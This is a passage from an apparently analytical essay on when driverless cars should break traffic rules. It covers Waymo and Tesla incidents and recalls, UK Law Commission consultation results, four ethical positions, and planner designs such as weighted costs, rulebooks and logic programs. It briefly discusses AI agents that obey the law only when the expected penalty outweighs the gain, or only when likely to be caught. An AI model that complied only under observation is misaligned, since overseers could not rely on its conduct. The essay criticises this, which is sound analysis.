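The California DMV's freeway ban took effect on November 11 and became public six days later. Potter reports that it will stay in force until Waymo proves that its cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to accept for the closed lanes because its cars had entered them in April, May, October and November.

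Waymo's recall over police hand signals followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). An officer's signals override the traffic light, so a car breaks the law if it sets off on green while an officer is holding it back.

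### Violations by design

Tesla's "rolling stop" is the clearest example of a deliberate violation, but it did not involve driverless cars. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software needs a human who watches the road and is ready to take over. From October 2020, test versions could pass through a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. Tesla's 2022 recall report set out the conditions:

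- The driver had enabled the feature in the settings.
- The car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
- Visibility was good enough.
- Every road entering the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

This behaviour was deliberate, not a perception error. Tesla's engineers had tried to identify the junctions where the added crash risk was close to zero, like the empty junction in the red-light example, where a rational driver would run the light. If the police stopped the car, the human at the wheel would get the ticket, so Tesla's expected fine was roughly zero.

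NHTSA thought that entering the junction without stopping could increase the risk of a crash. After two meetings with the agency in January 2022, Tesla agreed to disable the feature in nearly 54,000 cars. The company knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said there had been no safety issues because the cars went ahead only when the way was clear. He may have been right about the risk, but the regulator didn't accept low risk as a reason to break the rule.

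Tesla still lets drivers choose how aggressively the software drives. In October 2025, it added a speed profile called "Mad Max", with higher speeds and more lane changes than the existing "Hurry" profile. NHTSA asked the company for information and said that the human driver remained responsible for obeying traffic laws. A profile like this is less explicit about breaking the law than the rolling stop, and resembles the profit dial in the experiment by Köbis and colleagues.

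The same month, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving, such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. It began with 58 incident reports, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. We can't compare this number with Waymo's incidents, because a human supervises these Teslas. When one runs a red light, the human has also failed to intervene, and the reports leave out every case where the human braked in time. Tesla has since begun to run cars without a driver, but these reports don't cover them.

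Waymo has also made some deliberate choices, such as letting its cars cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck. Ludwick told Bindley that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive". A car can do this legally, for example by taking its turn at a junction faster or accepting a smaller gap in traffic. Slashdot's *Last Year Waymo's Autonomous Vehicles Got 589 Parking Tickets in San Francisco* quotes a 2025 Washington Post report, which found that the cars kept to speed limits but "routinely violate parking rules".

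A more assertive car may still break more rules by mistake, because it waits less when it is unsure. Waymo hasn't linked the I-280 incident or the illegal U-turn in San Bruno to this change, and there is no public evidence of a link.

### Who knew, and when?

It is easier to show that a company knew about a violation than to show that it wanted the violation to happen. Every parking ticket records a place and a time, so Waymo must have known about North Point Street. But a ticket doesn't show why the car stopped there. An engineer may have set a low penalty for stopping at illegal kerbs, or a network may have learned from human drivers to stop there.

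San Francisco could test whether fines affect where Waymo's cars stop by doubling the fine at a few of the busiest kerbs while keeping the same number of officers on patrol. If illegal stops fell only at those kerbs, Waymo would be weighing the fine against the benefit of stopping there. If nothing changed, either the fine would still be too low or the company wouldn't be taking it into account.

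Recall reports give causes, but companies write their own reports. Waymo's filing explains how its software came to drive past school buses, but not which other fixes the company considered or whether anyone had worked out what it would cost to keep the cars away from schools. The public doesn't know how many incidents there were because, according to Bot Mutiny, the filing NHTSA published hides the total. Brady (2025) reported for NPR that in late 2025 the agency thought it very likely there had been other incidents it didn't know about, since the cars were covering 2 million miles a week.

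NHTSA can demand much more information than it publishes. In its school-bus investigation, it asked Waymo about every alleged incident the company knew of, including cases where the bus had only begun to extend its stop arm. The dates of these incidents may matter more than their number, because if Waymo learned within days of the update that its cars were still passing school buses, it refused the Austin district's request knowing that the fix had failed.

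## When is it right for a driverless car to break a rule?

Whether a violation benefits the driver or operator doesn't settle whether it is right. On the motorway trip in Washington State, speeding left the driver slightly better off but society as a whole worse off. If a robotaxi creeps over the stop line at a red light to let an ambulance through, its operator gains nothing and may be fined, but few people would want the car to stay where it was.

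Most views on when a driverless car should break a rule come close to one of four positions:

- Strict compliance: the car never breaks a traffic rule. If a rule works badly, lawmakers should change it.
- Safety only: the car may break a rule to reduce danger, but not to save time.
- Careful driver: the car does what a careful and competent human would do, including the violations that such people customarily commit.
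- Full weighing: the car breaks a rule whenever the benefits to everyone, including saved time, exceed the costs to everyone.

All four let the car use an exception that the law itself provides.

### The case for each position

The argument for strict compliance is that elected lawmakers, not engineers, should decide how much danger and delay people have to accept. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019) summarises 178 replies to their 2018 consultation, several of which take this view. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, a charity, thought it "entirely wrong" to let automated cars do what the law forbids human drivers to do. In reply to the common argument that a car may need to speed to finish overtaking safely, the council said designers should keep the car out of such situations. Transport Systems Catapult, a research centre, warned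 that any tolerance above the speed limit would become the new limit as manufacturers competed for customers.

Traffic rules sometimes conflict, as when a driver can avoid hitting a child only by driving onto the pavement. The Metropolitan Police wanted cars to obey all relevant law and let only the human in charge break it, but a robotaxi has no such person on board.

Supporters of the safety-only position can say that traffic rules exist largely to prevent harm, so a violation that prevents harm serves the rule's purpose. California similarly requires companies to certify that their cars obey traffic law except when necessary for safety. The safety-only position still allows some danger for the sake of travel, since the safest vehicle, as the developer Mobileye pointed out, "never leaves the garage". A 30 mph limit already trades some safety for faster travel, so the car may drive at 30,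 but it can't choose to accept more danger than the limit allows.

The careful-driver position is based on predictability. People on the road expect others to follow local habits, and a car that doesn't can cause a crash while obeying every rule. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, cite a study by Goodall in which other vehicles rear-ended automated cars 4.8 times as often as they did human-driven ones. Goodall thought a likely reason was where and when the automated cars stopped at junctions.

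It is hard to decide which habits are careful. On Britain's 30 mph roads, 43% of cars in free-flowing traffic exceed the limit, so speeding is customary. Police tolerate a little of it, partly because their equipment isn't perfectly accurate and partly because they concentrate on worse offenders, but neither reason makes it careful.

The argument for full weighing is that lawmakers write rules for typical conditions, so following almost any rule will sometimes do more harm than good. Saving time is a benefit too, and people accept small risks for it every day. The main objection is that whoever weighs the benefits against the risks may be biased. A robotaxi operator earns more from faster trips, while pedestrians and cyclists bear much of the danger, so it has an interest in underestimating that danger.

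### Should a driverless car mount the pavement?

The Law Commissions asked whether a highly automated car should be able to mount the pavement for any of three purposes. Of the 124 people and organisations that engaged with the question, these numbers expressly said yes:

| Purpose | In favour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Letting an emergency vehicle pass | 70 | 56% |
| Avoiding a collision | 64 | 52% |
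| Keeping traffic moving | 46 | 37% |

Respondents chose to take part, so the figures don't measure public opinion. But support was clearly lower when the only benefit was saved time, which suggests that some respondents held something like the safety-only position.

Avoiding a collision got slightly less support than making room for an ambulance, probably because many respondents doubted that swerving would prevent harm. A car can make room for an ambulance at walking pace, but a car that swerves hits the kerb at speed. It may burst a tyre and go out of control, or hit someone its sensors couldn't see, such as a person coming out of a doorway. Transport Systems Catapult expected that swerving would extremely rarely be the best choice on 30 mph streets. If that is right, people who care only about safety and people who want strict compliance with the rules should both want the car to brake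 and stay on the road.

Disabled people had particular reasons to object. In a poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 28 people (80% of those who answered) said automated cars should never mount the pavement. One pointed out that deaf and blind people might not know an emergency vehicle was nearby, so they wouldn't expect a car to leave the road.

The Commissions also asked whether a car could ever exceed the speed limit within the tolerance that police allow. Of 123 respondents, about 60 said never and a similar number said sometimes. Support was much higher in a poll of 2,201 motorists by the RAC, a motoring organisation, in which 85% would allow it for safety, 75% to avoid braking sharply where the limit drops, and 68% to keep traffic flowing. Motorists gain from faster traffic, so a poll of pedestrians might well have turned out differently.

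In 2019, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission concluded that nobody could write a digital highway code with a precise rule for every situation, because nobody can predict every situation. Instead, they encouraged the government to consider a forum where developers and regulators could agree on how existing rules apply and explain to the public when a car might cross a white line or mount the pavement. One model was Singapore's guidance, which ranks road rules by importance, with safety as the main objective and traffic flow second. It covers crossing double white lines to pass an illegally parked car.

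The Commissions published their final report in January 2022, according to the Scottish Law Commission, and the Automated Vehicles Act followed in 2024. The Act requires an authorised car to be able to drive with an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. This standard is less demanding than never breaking a rule, but it doesn't specify which violations would be acceptable.

### Letting the public set the goals

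Reed and two of his co-authors had also worked on a 2020 report for the European Commission by Bonnefon and colleagues. One of its twenty recommendations was to consider carefully when automated cars might be allowed to break traffic rules. Another was to ensure that the cars cause no more physical harm than a suitable benchmark based on conventional driving.

Reed and colleagues took up the first of these recommendations, using the Law Commissions' two cases of speeding and mounting the pavement. They argue that present traffic rules don't suit automated cars because the rules rely on human judgement, in phrases such as "due care" and "reasonable consideration", and on loose enforcement. Police never see most small violations and often let the others go with a warning. An automated car records every instance of speeding, even by a small amount, so the authorities would have to decide whether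 to prosecute them all.

Special rules for automated cars wouldn't solve the problem either. Some respondents tried to draft them, for example by allowing a car to exceed the speed limit for no more than 5 or 10 seconds. But the right amount of extra speed depends on the bends, the pedestrians and whether there is a school nearby. If a rule allowed a car to mount the pavement in an emergency, the car would still have to work out what counts as one. If experts can't agree on two fairly simple cases, a complete list of exceptions isn't feasible.

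Reed and colleagues also doubted that a car could learn the right behaviour from examples. Crashes are rare in training data, and a system that copies drivers doesn't learn why they acted as they did, so it can't justify its choices afterwards. This part of their argument is weaker now. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) note in *Law-Following AI* that leading AI systems can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability. But even if a system can explain its choice, someone still has to decide which considerations matter most.

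One proposed solution is an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores each available action so the car can choose the best one. For speed, the formula might include the collision risk, the road, the weather, the vehicle and what other people are doing. It could also include how an action looks to others, since a car that squeezes past a café table at walking pace may hurt nobody but still frighten the people sitting there.

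Public bodies would set the function after consulting citizens, test it in simulation and revise it as evidence came in. An international body, such as the United Nations' road-safety forum, would design the framework. National ministries would choose the values, so a car might switch functions at a border. Manufacturers could make one car sportier than another within the limits of the function. Reed and colleagues reject the Ethical Knob of Contissa and colleagues, partly because a passenger who chose the egoistic setting might cause a pedestrian's death.

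This is a good answer to who should decide, but it leaves open what they should decide. A function with an enormous penalty for every violation gives strict compliance, and one that adds up everyone's time and injuries gives full weighing. Reed and colleagues want safety to come first, and everyone who answered their online poll at a 2021 conference on automated driving agreed that it should rank above comfort and travel time. But their function would also have to get the car to its destination within set parameters, including time, so it would still have to trade some safety for speed. No such function had been written when they published.

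Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, makes a more limited proposal, under which manufacturers would identify in advance the situations where ordinary rules may fail, such as an officer waving traffic through a red light, and show regulators what the car does in each. A remote helper would have defined powers, and the company would log how the helper used them. Reed and colleagues see a problem with treating exceptional situations separately, because unexpected events are hard to describe in advance.

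But many situations treated as exceptions are predictable. Axios reports that after driverless cars had blocked ambulances and driven into emergency scenes, the head of NHTSA told companies that such scenes are not "rare or extreme 'edge cases'". Regulators could test how cars respond to ambulances and blocked lanes now, without waiting for a general formula.

### Is a fine a price or a sanction?

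Full weighing is easier to defend if a fine is just the price of a violation. In *Prices and Sanctions*, the legal economist Robert Cooter (1984) defines a price as a payment for doing what is permitted and a sanction as a penalty for doing what is forbidden. By these definitions, a parking meter charges a price, while a fine for blocking a fire hydrant is a sanction, even if the driver pays the same amount.

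Prices and sanctions also affect behaviour differently. People respond to a price by adjusting how much they do, so a driver may park for a shorter time if the meter gets more expensive. A sanction imposes an abrupt penalty once behaviour becomes illegal, so most people stay within the law and small changes in the penalty have little effect.

Cooter advises lawmakers to charge for a harm if they can measure it accurately, and let people decide whether the activity is worth the price. If lawmakers know how people should behave but can't easily measure the harm of doing otherwise, they should set a standard and punish departures from it. According to the website Living Economics, prices also work particularly well when the cost of complying varies a lot from person to person.

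By this test, running a red light should carry a sanction. The harm ranges from nothing to several deaths, and nobody can calculate it on the spot, whereas the right behaviour is usually obvious. The law also doesn't let drivers simply pay to commit moving violations. A British driver can't pay extra to avoid penalty points, and California can take away a robotaxi company's permit even if the company pays its fines on time.

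Kerb space is different because a city can estimate how much a stopped car delays others, and a legal stop may be easy for one passenger and very difficult for another. There is a good case for putting a price on stopping, but the city has to set it. An operator that treats a parking fine as a fee assumes it has bought a permission that the city never sold, and the fine may not cover the harm. Parents in the Haifa day-care experiment made a similar assumption when they kept arriving late and paying the 10-shekel fine.

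### Does a harmless rule still bind?

Even if a fine is a sanction, some violations may not be morally wrong. The philosopher M. B. E. Smith argued in *Is There a Prima Facie Obligation to Obey the Law?* (1973) that we have no general moral reason to avoid an act just because it is illegal. A typical example is running a stop sign on an empty road. Nobody is hurt, delayed or frightened, so it is hard to see what is wrong with it.

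One argument for obeying traffic law is that drivers benefit when others obey it, so fairness requires them to obey it too. Smith replied that fairness matters only when obeying helps somebody or disobeying harms somebody, which isn't the case on an empty road. He also rejected the argument that citizens have consented to the law, because most have never done anything that amounts to consent.

He added that any duty to obey the law must be very weak. If it were serious, breaking the law would make an otherwise harmless act seriously wrong and a terrible act noticeably worse. But rolling through the empty junction doesn't seem seriously wrong, and murder wouldn't be much less wrong if it were legal.

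Smith's argument seems sound for a driver who knows that the road is empty, but a designer can't know that about every junction the car will meet. Suppose stopping takes three seconds, worth 1.7 cents at $20 an hour, and a crash would cost $2 million. Rolling through is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1-in-120-million chance of such a crash. A car would reach that limit if it wrongly judged the road to be empty once in 12 million times and crashed on a tenth of those occasions. Showing that a car did better would take data from far more than 100 million junctions. On these figures, weighing all the factors still favours stopping unless the company has extraordinarily good evidence.

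The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a more general reason to follow a rule. He argued that an authority's directions bind us if we do better by following them than by acting on our own judgement. Tired drivers who always stop when the rule requires it will avoid some crashes they would have if they decided at each junction whether to stop. A car with excellent sensors might need the rule less, but its makers would have to prove that.

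The objection "What if everyone did that?" is also stronger against a fleet of driverless cars than against one human driver, because every car with the same software behaves the same way. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) similarly notes that actions which are harmless when humans take them may do damage when AI systems take them at the speed and scale of software.

### Should cars adapt to people, or people to cars?

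The careful-driver position assumes that driverless cars should fit in with human habits. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids question this in *Automated Cars Meet Human Drivers*. They accept that a car that always obeys the law may clash with drivers who don't, and that this can cause crashes. But they point out that we could also change how people drive. If people speed, copying them adds more speeding cars, whereas putting speed limiters in human-driven cars would remove the mismatch and make the road safer.

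They go further and suggest that if automated driving becomes much safer than human driving, people may have a duty either to switch to it or to accept extra precautions when they drive themselves. Many drivers would resent this as a loss of freedom, though a speed limiter takes away less freedom than it seems to, because drivers have no legal right to speed.

Changing human drivers will take decades, however, because old cars stay on the road for so long. Until then, a compliant car has to share the road with impatient people, and some will take advantage of it. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* predicts that pedestrians will cross wherever they like once they learn that robotaxis always yield, and that delivery drivers will double-park in front of robotaxis because the cars will wait. If so, strict compliance would make blocked lanes more common.

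But a driverless car can be assertive without breaking rules. It can take its turn at a junction promptly, or report the delivery truck. The public also sometimes wants cars to yield to pedestrians. When the Law Commissions asked whether a car should ever "edge through" pedestrians at some risk of injuring them, about 60 of the 125 respondents were strongly against it, and about 30 argued in favour.

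Whether a driverless car should copy a human driving habit probably depends on whom the habit affects. Merging alternately in a traffic jam helps everyone, and a car that didn't do it would be a nuisance, so driverless cars have good reason to copy it. They don't have good reason to copy speeding through a residential street, which benefits drivers at the expense of people who never agreed to it.

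### Building cars to follow the law

Punishment deters people partly because they fear it. Software has no such fear, so its makers have to decide what role the law will play in its choices. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss this for AI agents, meaning systems that can do on a computer whatever a human expert can, and contrast two attitudes to law. The "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. obeys only when he would lose more than he gained by breaking the law. People who take what the philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "internal point of view" treat the rule itself as a guide to conduct.

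If we set the moral cost to zero, the decision rule for a single violation exactly describes Holmes's bad man. A planner that used this version would obey only where the expected fine was high enough. O'Keefe and colleagues call an AI agent like this a "henchman", because its main reason to obey is to keep the person or company it works for out of trouble. They argue that we don't have to accept such agents. We can design AI, unlike people, to treat the law as binding, and we can refuse to use systems that don't.

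They compare this with how the law treats companies, which are also artificial. American law doesn't rely on fines alone to make companies obey it. Directors who deliberately cause a company to break the law breach their duty of good faith, and they must also monitor the company for violations. These duties could be a problem for a robotaxi company whose board approves a profitable policy of illegal stops, or pays thousands of parking tickets without asking what causes them.

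The argument doesn't show that cars must always obey traffic rules, though, because O'Keefe and colleagues limit their claim to high-stakes settings, such as government, and to a broad set of important laws, such as the core of criminal and constitutional law. The rule against crossing a solid line hardly belongs in that set, although the ban on dangerous driving might. The argument still implies that a car's compliance with the law shouldn't depend on whether it is likely to be caught breaking it.

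The chance of being caught matters a great deal to what a self-interested driver will do, but it should play no part in deciding what the car ought to do. All four positions support this conclusion. Strict compliance forbids the violation whether or not there is a camera. Under the safety position, only the danger matters, and a camera doesn't change it. A careful driver drives carefully even when no police are around. In full weighing, the fine doesn't count because it only moves money from one party to another.

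### Four cases

The table applies the positions to four situations, assuming in each that the law makes no exception.

| | Strict compliance | Safety only | Careful driver | Full weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a red light's stop line for an ambulance | Stay | Move | Move | Move |
| Delivery truck blocking the lane | Wait | Wait, unless waiting is dangerous | Wait a little, then pass | Pass if the time saved outweighs the risk |
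| Traffic at 33 mph in a 30 zone | Drive at 30 | Drive at 30, unless 33 is safer | Disputed | Depends on how safe the car is |
| Double-parking for a pick-up | Find a legal space | Find a legal space | Disputed | Depends on how many people it delays |

In the ambulance case, strict compliance is the only position under which the car should stay where it is. Suppose, using invented figures, that blocking the ambulance for 30 seconds adds a 1-in-1,000 chance that the patient dies, while moving one car length into the junction adds a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of a fatal crash. Staying is then a thousand times as likely to cause a death. A defender of strict compliance can accept this and still hold that lawmakers, not cars, should correct bad rules. If lawmakers added an exception for drivers who carefully make way, the car should move under all four positions.

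In the blocked-lane case, the disagreement is about whether saving time can ever justify breaking a rule. Waiting behind the truck is usually safe, so the safety-only car waits unless waiting becomes dangerous, for example because drivers behind it start pulling out where they can't see. A car that weighs all the factors also counts the delay. If the wait costs $1 and a crash costs $2 million, as in the Hand formula example, passing is worthwhile when the added risk of a crash is below 1 in 2 million. If five other people are stuck behind the car, the wait costs $6 and the threshold rises to 1 in 333,000. The careful driver reaches a similar answer without doing the arithmetic.

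Supporters of the safety-only position disagree about whether to match the 33 mph traffic because they disagree about the facts. Transport Canada told the Law Commissions that differences in speed between vehicles can contribute to collisions, which is a reason to keep up. But the exponential model predicts about 34% more injury crashes at 33 mph than at 30, so matching the traffic is safer only if driving at 30 among faster cars raises the risk by more than that. The rear-end collisions Goodall discussed don't show that it does, because he linked them to stopping at junctions, not to obeying the speed limit.

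Driving at 33 mph instead of 30 saves 11 seconds a mile, worth 6 cents at $20 an hour. If injury crashes rise by 34%, the extra speed is worthwhile only if such crashes cost less than about 18 cents a mile at 30 mph. The safer the car already is, the more easily it meets this condition, so full weighing has the slightly strange result of letting the safest cars speed the most. People who think safer cars should make streets safer rather than trips faster will reject full weighing for this reason.

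Taxi drivers double-park all the time, so a car that follows local custom would do the same, while one that follows the most careful drivers would look for a space. A car that weighs all the factors would ignore the custom and consider everyone affected. If stopping for a minute saves the passenger a two-minute walk but delays 20 people by 10 seconds each, the total delay is 200 seconds, more than the 120 saved. With only two people behind, the delay totals 20 seconds, so double-parking may be justified, provided no cyclist has to swerve into traffic to get round the car.

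A city could remove much of this last disagreement by marking out short-stay spaces on busy streets and charging for them by the minute. The operator would then pay for a permitted stop, and even a strictly compliant car could pick up its passenger there. Streetsblog USA's *We Must Price and Manage The Curb* (2026) calls on cities to charge for kerb space before robotaxi fleets grow.

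## How can a car be programmed to decide?

Engineers have to turn whichever of the four positions they favour into software. The planner can compare several possible paths and follow the best one. At the blocked lane, it might compare waiting behind the delivery truck with crossing the solid line to get round it. Its choice depends on how the engineers have defined "best".

### Putting a price on every rule

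One option is to add up the costs of each path and choose the cheapest:

total cost = cost of delay + expected crash loss + weight₁ × violation₁ + weight₂ × violation₂ + …

Each violation term measures how badly the path breaks one rule, and its weight sets how much that matters. The weights replace a human driver's moral reluctance to break the rules.

Suppose again that a three-minute wait costs $1 and that passing the truck carries a 1-in-10-million chance of a $2 million crash, an expected cost of 20 cents. If the engineers charge 50 cents for crossing the line, passing costs 70 cents and the car passes. If they charge $5, passing costs $5.20, and the car waits unless it expects to be stuck for more than about 16 minutes. With any finite charge, the car will break the rule if the expected delay is long enough.

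The penalty can also depend on how serious the violation is. The planner in *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) applies almost no penalty while the car obeys a rule, and roughly the square of the violation once the car breaks it. For collisions, it measures violations in units of half a metre, so a violation of half a metre gets a penalty of about 1 and a violation of one metre about 4. The planner also adjusts each rule's penalty for its typical size before combining them, so that rules measured in large numbers don't dominate.

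Squaring makes the penalty for small violations very small. A car that is 10 centimetres over a line receives a hundredth of the penalty for being a metre over. That may be reasonable for a lane marking, but a car that stops 10 centimetres past the line at a Stop sign has still committed an offence.

A weighted sum also lets many small benefits outweigh one important rule. If six people are waiting behind the truck, a three-minute delay costs $6, so the car crosses the line even at the $5 charge. Supporters of full weighing would approve, but anyone who thinks saving time can't justify a violation needs a different kind of planner.

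### Ranking the rules instead

Under a strict ranking, doing better on less important rules can't make up for breaking a more important one. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe such a ranking, which they used at the driverless-car developer nuTonomy. In a rulebook, each path gets a score for each rule, which is zero if the path obeys the rule and rises the more it breaks it. If the rules have a complete order, the planner compares two paths on the most important rule first and chooses the one with the lower score. It looks at the next rule only if the scores are equal.

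In one of their examples, which is similar to the blocked-lane case, an obstacle stands in the car's lane and the car has four possible paths. A score of 1 means the path breaks the rule.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave the lane, shorter route | 0 | 1 | 0 |
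| Leave the lane, longer route | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Censi and colleagues rank blockage first and path length last. This rules out staying behind the obstacle, since every other path gets past it. They deliberately leave the other two rules, lane keeping and clearance, unranked at first, so the rulebook doesn't determine whether the car should squeeze past or leave the lane. The car squeezes past if engineers then rank lane keeping higher, and leaves the lane by the shorter route if they rank clearance higher.

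When a delivery truck leaves no room to pass within the lane, the car crosses the line under both rankings. If lane keeping ranked above blockage, the car would stay behind the truck until it left. None of these rankings makes the car wait for a while and then pass, as a human would. Engineers can produce that behaviour by changing the blockage score, for example by counting only the delay beyond the first 60 seconds. A shorter expected wait then scores zero, so the car follows the lane-keeping rule and waits. If the expected wait is longer, the blockage score is above zero and the car passes.

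A slow cyclist is a harder case. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) asked experts about a commuter with an important meeting whose automated car catches up with a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. The road has double solid yellow lines, and the opposite lane is empty for the moment. Because the cyclist doesn't block the road, a rule that lets the car cross the lines only when the road is blocked would keep it behind the cyclist, even though following for ten minutes would delay the passenger by five minutes.

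Strict ranking also handles small risks badly. If the top rule's score were the chance of a crash, the car would wait behind the truck for hours to avoid a 1-in-10-million risk. Engineers can prevent this by scoring any risk below some threshold as zero. But to choose the threshold, they have to decide how much risk is acceptable to get past the truck, which is the trade-off the ranking was supposed to avoid.

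How a violation is scored matters as much as the order of the rules. If speeding is a yes-or-no rule, a car that has to exceed the limit has no reason to keep the excess small. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying the time spent above the limit by the largest excess. In a 45 km/h zone, ten seconds at up to 50 km/h would score 50, and ten seconds at up to 65 km/h would score 200.

In another example from Censi and colleagues, the car is going too fast to stop and must hit either an obstacle or an oncoming car. Their ranking puts avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car hits the obstacle. This protects the company from liability, but because the ranking is strict, the car would also accept a severe collision caused by somebody else to avoid a minor one that would be its own fault. Engineers who care more about injuries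 than about blame should give priority to avoiding harm, which Censi and colleagues suggest measuring by the kinetic energy transferred to people's bodies.

Once all the rules are ranked, a program can search for the path that breaks the least important rules by the smallest amount. Engineers call this minimum-violation planning. Aptiv's *Reaching Safety at Scale May Involve Some "Rule Breaking"* gives a double-parked truck as a reason to cross solid lines and recommends a ranking that includes common driving practice as well as formal rules.

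Researchers are still developing the method, for example in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026). *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) applies a ranking of objectives to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Its algorithm goes through the objectives from most to least important and discards actions that do badly on each. Doing well on a less important objective can't bring a discarded action back, and at least one action always remains.

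### Does a ranking match human judgement?

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 19 rules and simulated traffic scenes for testing driverless cars. It reports that the rules have more than 10³⁵ possible orders. To keep the choice manageable, it sorts them into seven groups and ranks the groups. Avoiding collisions comes first, followed by rules such as staying on the correct side of the road. Progress towards the destination and passenger comfort come last.

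With that order, a car would never cross a solid line into the oncoming lane to get past the truck, because progress ranks too low. In the example by Censi and colleagues, the car crosses because blockage ranks above lane keeping. Whether the car crosses therefore depends on the order chosen. Chang and colleagues treat their order as a starting point and expect users to change it, for example by moving progress above road rules for an ambulance on duty.

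In 92 traffic scenes, the ranking agreed with the majority's preferences between pairs of paths about 81% of the time, close to the 84% for a typical individual. Choosing a separate order for each scene raised the agreement to about 86%, although fitting the order to the same judgements probably inflates this figure. In one scene, pedestrians walked up close to the car. Under the standard ranking, the car swerved to keep its distance, but people mostly preferred it to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

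The comparison doesn't help with the blocked lane, however. Chang and colleagues couldn't include progress with the data they had, so they didn't test whether people think saving time can justify crossing a line.

They also ran two driving programs through simulated scenes. The programs broke at least one rule in 77% to 99% of runs, depending on the program and the type of scene. These figures don't show how often such programs would break rules in ordinary traffic, because the test searched for situations where they failed, and the rules included keeping a generous distance from other cars.

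### Can large weights do the same job?

Weights can reproduce a ranking of rules if they are far enough apart. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, breaking the top rule adds a larger penalty than breaking the other three together. But this works only if the planner treats each rule as either broken or not. If the penalty grows with the size of the violation, a large violation of a minor rule can outweigh a small violation of a major one.

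In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) accept this limitation in return for speed. Their planner, from the Daimler Truck subsidiary TORC Robotics, makes a new plan ten times a second. A strict ranking would require a separate calculation for each level every time, so they use a single weighted sum instead. The squares of violations of safety, regulations, comfort and efficiency are weighted by 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1 respectively. A violation on the regulations level therefore has to be about 32 times as large as one on the safety level to add the same penalty, since 32² is roughly 1,000. Between comfort and efficiency, the ratio is only 10. The levels use different units, so these ratios have no simple physical meaning.

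In simulations of 150 scenes recorded by Waymo, the planner scored 93.6% for compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules, against 93.7% for a replay of the human driver and 91.5% and 91.8% for two other planners. Giving all four levels the same weight increased the gap with the human driver from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising every weight to 100 million made the gap 1.03 points, so the order of the levels mattered more than the size of the penalties.

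Results for some rules differed from the average. The planner scored 2.3 points below the human on speed limits and 2.1 points below on staying on the drivable surface, mainly in the hardest scenes. It has no specific term for 12 of the 25 rules in the full test, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crosswalks. It did well on some of these because the situations they cover rarely came up.

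The blocked lane shows another limitation, because the planner looks only three seconds ahead. Waiting that long costs less than two cents at $20 an hour, so a planner that weighed this delay against a 50-cent charge for crossing the line would never cross. Another part of the software therefore has to estimate how long the truck will stay and decide whether to go round it. In the tests by Hajieghrary and colleagues, the route came from the recorded human driver, who had already largely decided whether to wait or pass.

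### Rules as a logic program

Sartor and Wyner are developing a program at Swansea University that checks whether a proposed action is allowed under the Highway Code, whereas weights and rankings compare paths. They assume that a machine-learning system drives the car and proposes the actions.

One approach is to write the traffic rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into the programming language Prolog. A person can therefore compare the program with the Highway Code without knowing Prolog. For example, the Logical English version of rule 171, the Stop-sign rule, lists three conditions: the vehicle is at the junction, it sees a stop sign and it sees a solid white line. Prolog then works out what follows from the rules and the facts.

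The vehicle gives the program three kinds of information. Its "beliefs" are what its sensors detect, such as a red traffic light. Its "intention" is the proposed action, such as entering the junction. Its "justification" is the broader goal of that action, such as taking a patient to hospital. If the light is red and no exception applies, the program outputs that the vehicle can't enter.

The vehicle may go anyway, so two other programs deal with violations. One, a detector, does the job of a traffic camera. In the earlier version by Sartor and colleagues, it has access to the state of the traffic light and the vehicle's position and speed. If the light is red and the vehicle isn't stopped, the detector records a "potential violation", whatever the reason the vehicle went.

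A validator, in the role of a police officer or judge, then classes the violation as mitigated if the rules allowed that vehicle to go, as with an ambulance, and as punishable if they didn't. In the later version, the validator also receives the vehicle's record of the event, including what it detected and the steps of its reasoning.

Sartor and colleagues tested this in a simple simulation with three roads and two junctions, one with traffic lights and one with stop signs. The encoded rules cover only junctions, so an engineer would have to add the rule against crossing a solid line before the program could handle the blocked lane. If the engineer also included the British exception for passing a stationary vehicle on a clear road, the car could pass; otherwise it would have to wait or knowingly break the rule.

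Sartor and Wyner offer a way around this, but it is far too broad. Their listing makes exceptions for emergency vehicles and for any vehicle that has a justification, whatever it is. Being in a hurry would excuse the car as completely as carrying a dying patient. The car also passes its justification to the validator. If the validator applied the same exception, it would excuse every violation that came with a justification.

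A better version would list the acceptable reasons for breaking a rule and the evidence each one requires. The validator could then check whether there really was a patient and whether breaking that particular rule helped.

### Spending tokens on violations

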